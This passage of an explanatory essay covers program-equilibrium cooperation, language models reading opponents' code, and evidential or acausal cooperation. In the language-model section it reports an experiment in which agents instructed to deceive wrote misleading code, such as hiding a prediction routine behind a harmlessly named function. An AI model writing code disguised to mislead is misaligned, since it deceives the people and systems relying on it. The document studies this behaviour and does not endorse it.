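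The wording of a program's code couldn't affect the results of the 2014 tournament, because no program saw another's code. But the repeated rounds let programs punish defection without predicting it. One entry that ran no simulations had the second-highest average score, so the tournament doesn't show how much of the cooperation depended on simulation.

### Language models that read and write programs

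Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models read code when its wording changes. They took 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from a public library and asked models whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. They then disguised the code by removing comments and replacing every name with a random string, which leaves the strategy's behaviour unchanged.

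The best model, o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time on the original code and 84.2% on the disguised code. Some weaker models lost more accuracy on the disguised code. Qwen 2.5 Coder, answering without step-by-step reasoning, fell from 68.5% to 49.8%. All the models had more trouble with strategies that act at random.

An error rate of 16% is well below CliqueBot's limit of 40%, but an opponent's designer can look for strategies that the model misjudges. The question also has the same weakness as TitForTatBot's test, because a strategy can cooperate with an unconditional cooperator and exploit everyone else.

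In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs for a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and for a game about collecting coins. Each program received its opponent's current code as input. The agents played ten matches in all, and after each one they saw the code their opponent had just used and wrote new programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents simply to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively, and some to deceive their opponents when this would help.

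The deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often, and only they regularly wrote code designed to mislead, according to another language model that classified the programs. One planned to hide a routine for predicting its opponent's next move behind a function whose name suggested a simple rule. On average, though, the deceptive agents didn't score much more than their opponents.

The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. After that, the agents responded to each other mainly by rewriting their programs between matches. Only 9.9% of the later programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program. These matches therefore tested learning from earlier matches more than cooperation based on reading code.

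A third experiment directly tested programs that were worded differently. In each of ten runs, DeepSeek-V3 independently wrote two programs meant to cooperate with programs similar to themselves, and the two then played 20 rounds. The programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round in which both cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

CliqueBot would have defected throughout unless the texts matched exactly. But the same model wrote both programs from the same instructions, which suggested cooperating at first and falling back on tit for tat if the code analysis was inconclusive. Two programs that ignored each other's code and played tit for tat would have cooperated every time. The experiment also included no program designed to look similar and defect, so it is weak evidence on whether these programs can resist exploitation.

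### Strategies written in prose

Glass tested nine strategies, each set out in a short document in ordinary language instead of code. In each encounter, the first player can share 60 units equally with the second or keep them all. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read both players' documents and decided what the first player's strategy required. Every strategy met every other, and a copy of itself, in both roles. Glass assumes that each extra unit is worth less than the one before, so when the first player shares, it loses about a fifth as much value as the second gains.

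A strategy called Mirror, which shares with anyone who would share with it, came first with 59.06 points. Always sharing earned 48.08 and always keeping earned 40.43, the two lowest scores. Two copies of Mirror could both share or both keep without contradiction, like two FairBots with no grounding probability. The model chose sharing, apparently because it read that as the author's intention. This avoids endless simulation without random grounding, but the outcome then depends on the model's judgement.

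The runners-up treat unconditional cooperators differently. Cooperation coalition, with 59.01 points, does not share with them because they also reward defectors. Chivalry, with 57.65, treats each player as that player would treat an unconditional cooperator. The two therefore do not share with each other, although both are meant to reward cooperation and deter selfishness. Compared with Mirror, Cooperation coalition kept everything in five more encounters but received no share from Chivalry, and it finished 0.05 points behind. A player that exploits unconditional cooperators can therefore lose the cooperation of others even when no program is misread.

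To test the reading, Glass had two more models repeat all 81 decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the original model on 79 and Claude Fable 5 on 78. The five disputed decisions all involved borderline cases, such as whether a strategy was generous enough to defectors to deserve punishment. Misreading therefore seems concentrated in particular pairs of strategies. Glass expects language models to handle paraphrases, but this test gave every model the same wording.

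### A test procedure

A designer can combine these lessons in three steps.

1. Change the opponent's wording but keep its design. Add spaces and comments, rename variables and reverse the order of the conditions. Then try a different ε and a different method, such as proof instead of simulation. Both players should still earn close to 2.
2. Change the opponent's behaviour but keep its wording nearly the same. Replace one "cooperate" with "defect", or add an instruction that overrides the rest. Include programs that behave well only towards CooperateBot, and programs that answer just after the time limit. A player who submits one of these should earn less than 2.
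3. Add reading errors and repeat both steps. Vary how often the errors occur, whether they go in both directions, and whether they affect every simulation or only the real encounter.

The designer should make the reworded opponents by editing code, not by searching for programs that behave alike. A reworded CliqueBot defects against every program except copies of its new text, so it behaves exactly like DefectBot in all other encounters.

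Each pair also needs many runs. If two programs independently cooperate 92% of the time, a player's average payoff over 100 runs has a standard error of about 0.08, which is too large to reliably tell 1.85 from 1.98. With 1,000 runs, the standard error falls to about 0.03.

Repeating the first step with errors matters because some pairs of programs fail only when their designs differ and misreading also occurs. A proof-based FairBot that requires its opponent's cooperation to be certain and an ε-grounded FairBot cooperate with each other when simulations are accurate. If simulations are wrong even one time in a thousand, the proof-based FairBot always defects against the ε-grounded one.

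## Judge whether cooperation survives with no inspection at all

Every test in the procedure above requires someone to run the programs against each other, which nobody can do in *acausal trade*. The EA Forum entry *Acausal trade* describes it as a speculative form of cooperation between agents who cannot affect or communicate with each other, but who predict each other's decisions well enough to act for each other's benefit. Each agent helps because it expects the other to do the same.

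Such help matters only to agents who care about places they will never see. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, imagines an agent who wants to reduce suffering but lives where little suffering remains. It can serve its own values a little more, or do a hundred times as much good by the values of agents elsewhere, for example by creating a happy society that produces art. Far away, an agent who values art lives in a world full of both art and suffering, and it could easily relieve the suffering. Both do better if each serves the other's values. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, but neither player can read the other's program, send a message or find out afterwards what the other did.

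### Following inspection to its limit

If cooperation tolerates some noise, perhaps acausal trade is just the case where the noise is total. The earlier results don't support this.

An ε-grounded FairBot stops rewarding cooperation well before its simulations become uninformative. Two CliqueBots that defect when they can't read each other stay in equilibrium no matter how rarely they succeed in reading each other, but their payoffs approach zero as successful readings become rarer.

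Cooperation based on similarity thresholds survives the most inspection error, since players can adjust the thresholds to uniform errors of any size. But the measured difference must still depend on the policies the players submit. Without any measurement, the players lose the full 2 points at once.

If nothing a player submits can change what the other program receives, no deviation can be detected. A theorem by Duclaux and colleagues then implies that mutual defection is the only pure outcome.

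### A model built from general knowledge

A supporter of acausal trade can reply that the other agent's belief does vary with what a player does. Someone who understood physics, evolution and game theory well enough might work out how distant agents think. With an accurate model, they would correctly predict whether each agent cooperates or defects, even though no signal had passed between them.

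However, this kind of accuracy may not deter anyone from defecting. Suppose distant agents come in two equally common types. 90% of type A agents cooperate, and 10% of type B agents do. A model that uses only an agent's type predicts that every A will cooperate and every B will defect, so it is right 90% of the time. The other player cooperates whenever the model predicts cooperation. An agent who knows that it is type A earns 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting, because the prediction is the same either way. A simulation with a 10% error rate is also right 90% of the time, but an agent who switches to defection reduces its chance of being predicted to cooperate from 90% to 10%.

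The supporter therefore needs a model that follows the agent's reasoning, including any reasoning that ends in "nobody can see me, so I'll defect". Such a model is much harder to build. Each agent's model must also include the other's model of it, and the known ways to stop this regress require code that neither agent has. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, expects that probably only superhuman AI systems could trade by simulating each other this way.

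Without inspection, the argument for cooperating is incomplete even if the opponent has a perfect model of the player. When the opponent can inspect programs, a player who submits a different program changes what the opponent believes. Without inspection, submitting a different program doesn't change the opponent's model, so the argument works only if the player may treat the model's accuracy as a reason to cooperate. Causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about whether the player may do so.

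### Errors that nobody can correct

The error rate of a reading depends on things like the file and the connection, and a designer can measure it by running the reader on known programs. The accuracy of a general model depends on how far the laws and pressures that shape distant agents also determine their decisions. Nobody can measure this accuracy, because nobody ever observes those decisions.

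Reading errors are often independent, so repetition helps. A program that takes three independent readings, each with a 10% chance of being wrong, and goes with the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Repetition doesn't correct a mistaken theory, because the theory gives the same wrong answer each time. The difference is larger with many partners. A model with an independent 5% chance of misjudging each of 1,000 agents will misjudge about 50, but one with a 5% chance that its whole theory is wrong may misjudge all 1,000.

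A player who suspects a misreading can compare copies or ask for a confirmation, although the electronic mail game shows that confirmations can fail to produce coordination. Distant agents can do neither, so an agent who overestimates how many others cooperate will keep giving up 1 unit of payoff each time without ever learning of the mistake. Treutlein's model assumes common knowledge of the situation, including the probabilities of the different types. Treutlein is unsure how far cooperation breaks down without this assumption, and suggests replacing it with common p-belief.

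A sceptic can argue from these points that if the agents can check on each other, the trade isn't acausal, and if they can't, neither has much reason to think the other is similar enough to cooperate with. A defender can answer that people already act on rough predictions of strangers, ancestors and descendants, without proofs or exact simulations. But people learned to make those predictions by seeing many earlier predictions succeed or fail.

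### When one choice is evidence about another

Players can also cooperate because they are similar. Two exact copies who face the same decision will make the same choice, so if one cooperates, the other does too. In 1983 Douglas Hofstadter named this kind of reasoning *superrationality*. A player can't gain by planning a private exception. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who decides that everyone should cooperate unless their name is Dennis. The other players have no reason to exempt Dennis, but each has the same reason to exempt themselves.

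Kundu and colleagues define an equilibrium for players who are similar but not identical. Let b be the probability a player assigns to the other making the same change of strategy. A strategy that both players use is a *b-similarity equilibrium* if neither expects to gain by changing it, given that the other makes the same change with probability b and otherwise keeps the original strategy.

Suppose both players cooperate and player 1 considers defecting. With probability b player 2 defects as well and player 1 earns 0. Otherwise player 1 earns 3. Cooperation is stable if

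2 ≥ 3(1 − b), or b ≥ 1/3.

If both players defect, player 1 would earn 2b − (1 − b) = 3b − 1 on average by switching to cooperation, so mutual defection is stable only if b ≤ 1/3. If b is above 1/3, mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium of this kind. In a program game, by contrast, two DefectBots are in equilibrium no matter how well the programs can read each other.

In the game the language models played, the threshold is one half. When the researchers set Gemini 3 Flash to reason longer, it switched sharply from defection to cooperation around that point, as the calculation predicts.

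The number b differs from the rate of agreement. Two CooperateBots always agree, but if someone replaced one with DefectBot, the other would still cooperate. Oesterheld notes that if two similar agents make the same decision over and over, their recorded decisions have no correlation, because neither agent's decision varies. A similarity score may be a poor guide to b for the same reason.

### One threshold with two sources

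Noisy simulation has the same threshold and differs only in the source of k, the amount by which the other player's chance of cooperating rises when a player switches from defection to cooperation. The player loses 1 and gains 3k by switching, so the switch is worth making if k is at least 1/3.

| | Noisy simulation by FairBot | Correlated choice |
|---|---|---|
| Value of k | (1 − ε)(1 − 2η) | b |
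| What links the two choices | FairBot runs the program the player submits | The players reason alike |
| If someone replaced only one player's program | FairBot's chance of cooperating would change | The other player's action would stay the same |
| How to estimate k | Run FairBot against both versions | Judge how far the players' reasoning coincides |

*Causal decision theory* evaluates an action by its effects, while *evidential decision theory* evaluates it by what the player should expect after learning that they have taken it. The two theories agree when a player submits a program to FairBot, because FairBot simulates that program. Submitting a cooperative program makes FairBot more likely to cooperate and is also evidence that it will.

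If the choices are only correlated, a causal decision theorist sets k to 0 and defects even at b = 1, because defecting saves 1 whatever the other player does. An evidential decision theorist uses b instead. Kundu and colleagues accept that their equilibrium requires some evidential reasoning, and offer it mainly as a description of how language models behave. They cite evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7 in which more capable models tended to be more favourable to evidential decision theory. Philosophers lean towards causal decision theory. In a survey that Oesterheld cites, about 30% took the causal side in Newcomb's problem, the standard test case, and about 20% took the evidential side.

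The theories can recommend the same choice if it is made early enough. In another of Oesterheld's examples, someone learns that a perfect predictor will copy them overnight and that they will play against the copies the next day. A causal decision theorist would commit that evening to cooperating, because the commitment will cause every copy to cooperate. After the copying, the choice can no longer have that effect. A designer who submits a program for others to simulate is in the same position as the person that evening, but someone dealing with distant agents is not, because those agents aren't copies of anyone's future self.

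Critics of evidential decision theory object that correlations can mislead. In a well-known example, a gene makes people chew gum and also causes fatal throat abscesses. Far more gum-chewers die, but the gum lowers the risk for people with the gene and for people without it, so avoiding it would be a mistake. Oesterheld answers that when agents reason similarly, their decisions are linked logically, not through a shared cause like the gene. Even an evidential theorist might chew the gum, because someone who decides by thinking about the study learns little about their genes from the decision.

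The agents of types A and B are in much the same position as the gum-chewers. An agent that didn't know its type would expect 1.7 from cooperating and 0.3 from defecting, because cooperating would be evidence that it was an A. Once it knows its type, its choice gives it no further evidence about the prediction. An agent should therefore count only the correlation that remains after accounting for everything it knows about itself.

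### How much correlation a large world needs

*Evidential cooperation in large worlds* applies this reasoning to a universe large enough to contain many agents who think somewhat alike but want different things. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* lists work on the idea, though the organisation doesn't currently treat it as a research priority.

For any one distant agent, b is probably far below a third. Oesterheld replies that large numbers can make up for weak correlation. If one agent's cooperation makes each of a billion others 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, it can expect 10 million more cooperators. Hofstadter's game shows the effect on a small scale. Each of 20 participants can either give every other participant $2 or take $5. If cooperating raises each of the other 19 participants' chance of cooperating by k, it brings in $38 × k on average, so it pays once k exceeds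 about 13%. With only two participants it would never pay, because it could bring in at most $2.

Larger groups help less when the players split a fixed benefit. In a game that Kundu and colleagues analyse, each contribution grows by half and all players share it equally. The required b is 50% with three players and 65% with 20, and it approaches two thirds as more players join.

Treutlein's model brings out another complication, which is that some of the correlated agents share one's own values. When they cooperate, they too give up something one cares about. Suppose there are N other agents with your values and N with different ones, and each act of cooperation costs the agent's own values 1 and gives the other values 3. Your cooperation raises the chance that each agent of your own kind cooperates by kₛ, and the chance for each agent of the other kind by kₒ. Your values then gain

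3Nkₒ − Nkₛ − 1.

With N = 1,000 and both correlations at 1%, your values gain 30 − 10 − 1 = 19 from cooperating. If agents of your own kind are certain to do as you do, and kₒ is still 1%, your values lose 971. For large N, cooperating produces a net gain if kₒ is more than a third of kₛ. The obstacle to cooperation is therefore correlation mainly with your own kind, rather than weak correlation in itself.

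Treutlein gives an example with two equally likely types of player, in which players of the same type always act alike. A player who cooperates produces 2 units of value for each type, while one who defects produces 3 for its own type and nothing for the other. With one other player of unknown type, defecting is better even if the two types' choices are perfectly correlated, with an expected value of 4.5 against 4 for cooperating. With ten others and the same correlation, cooperating is better, with 22 against 18.

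One objection is that people may correlate only with near-copies, who want the same things and so have nothing to trade. Oesterheld replies that a way of making decisions doesn't fix what an agent wants, so two agents could both use evidential decision theory in pursuit of different goals. This makes a positive kₒ plausible, but it doesn't support any particular ratio of kₒ to kₛ. Some agents might even do the opposite of what a given agent does, but there is a limit to how common this can be, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C act alike.

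Doubt about whether the other type exists also reduces the gains from trade. In one of Treutlein's examples, the value of resources spent on either type's goals grows with the square root of the amount spent. The gains are then roughly proportional to the square of the probability that the other type exists, so halving that probability leaves about a quarter of the gains. The gains fall more slowly if returns are logarithmic.

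### Where the beliefs come from

Treutlein analyses these trades with *dependency equilibria*, a concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. A dependency equilibrium is a joint belief about everyone's actions in which each action that might occur is the best one for its player, given what that action implies about the others. Suppose two players have a 99% chance of both cooperating and a 1% chance of both defecting. A player who cooperates can expect a payoff of 2, compared with 0 for one who defects. As the chance of both defecting shrinks to zero, this becomes an equilibrium in which both always cooperate.

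Treutlein proves that any fixed choice of actions is a dependency equilibrium if it gives every player at least as much as some Nash equilibrium does. But if the players' actions are independent, the only dependency equilibria are the Nash equilibria. The theory therefore shows which outcomes correlated agents could sustain, but not whether any particular agents are correlated.

Forming the right conditional beliefs is also circular. To predict what a similar agent will do if it cooperates, an agent has to predict the other's reasoning, which includes the same prediction about the first agent. Treutlein acknowledges this and quotes a comment by Max Daniel, who links the circularity to doubts about whether the idea has practical implications for humans. Treutlein replies that people need some beliefs about other agents even if they can't solve the problem completely, and suggests that a simple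 rule from bargaining theory might occur to many agents independently. Such a rule could help correlated agents settle on the same deal, but uncorrelated agents would still have no reason to keep to it.

Better information can destroy this kind of cooperation. In Oesterheld's version of Hofstadter's game, a postal worker who predicts people's replies almost perfectly tells each participant what the others will choose. A participant's own choice then reveals almost nothing new about the others, so defecting is better whatever the prediction, and nearly everyone defects. Evidential reasoners can avoid this by committing to cooperate before they hear the prediction. So a designer who expects the players to learn about each other later has an evidential reason to submit a program committed to cooperating, even if nobody will ever read it.
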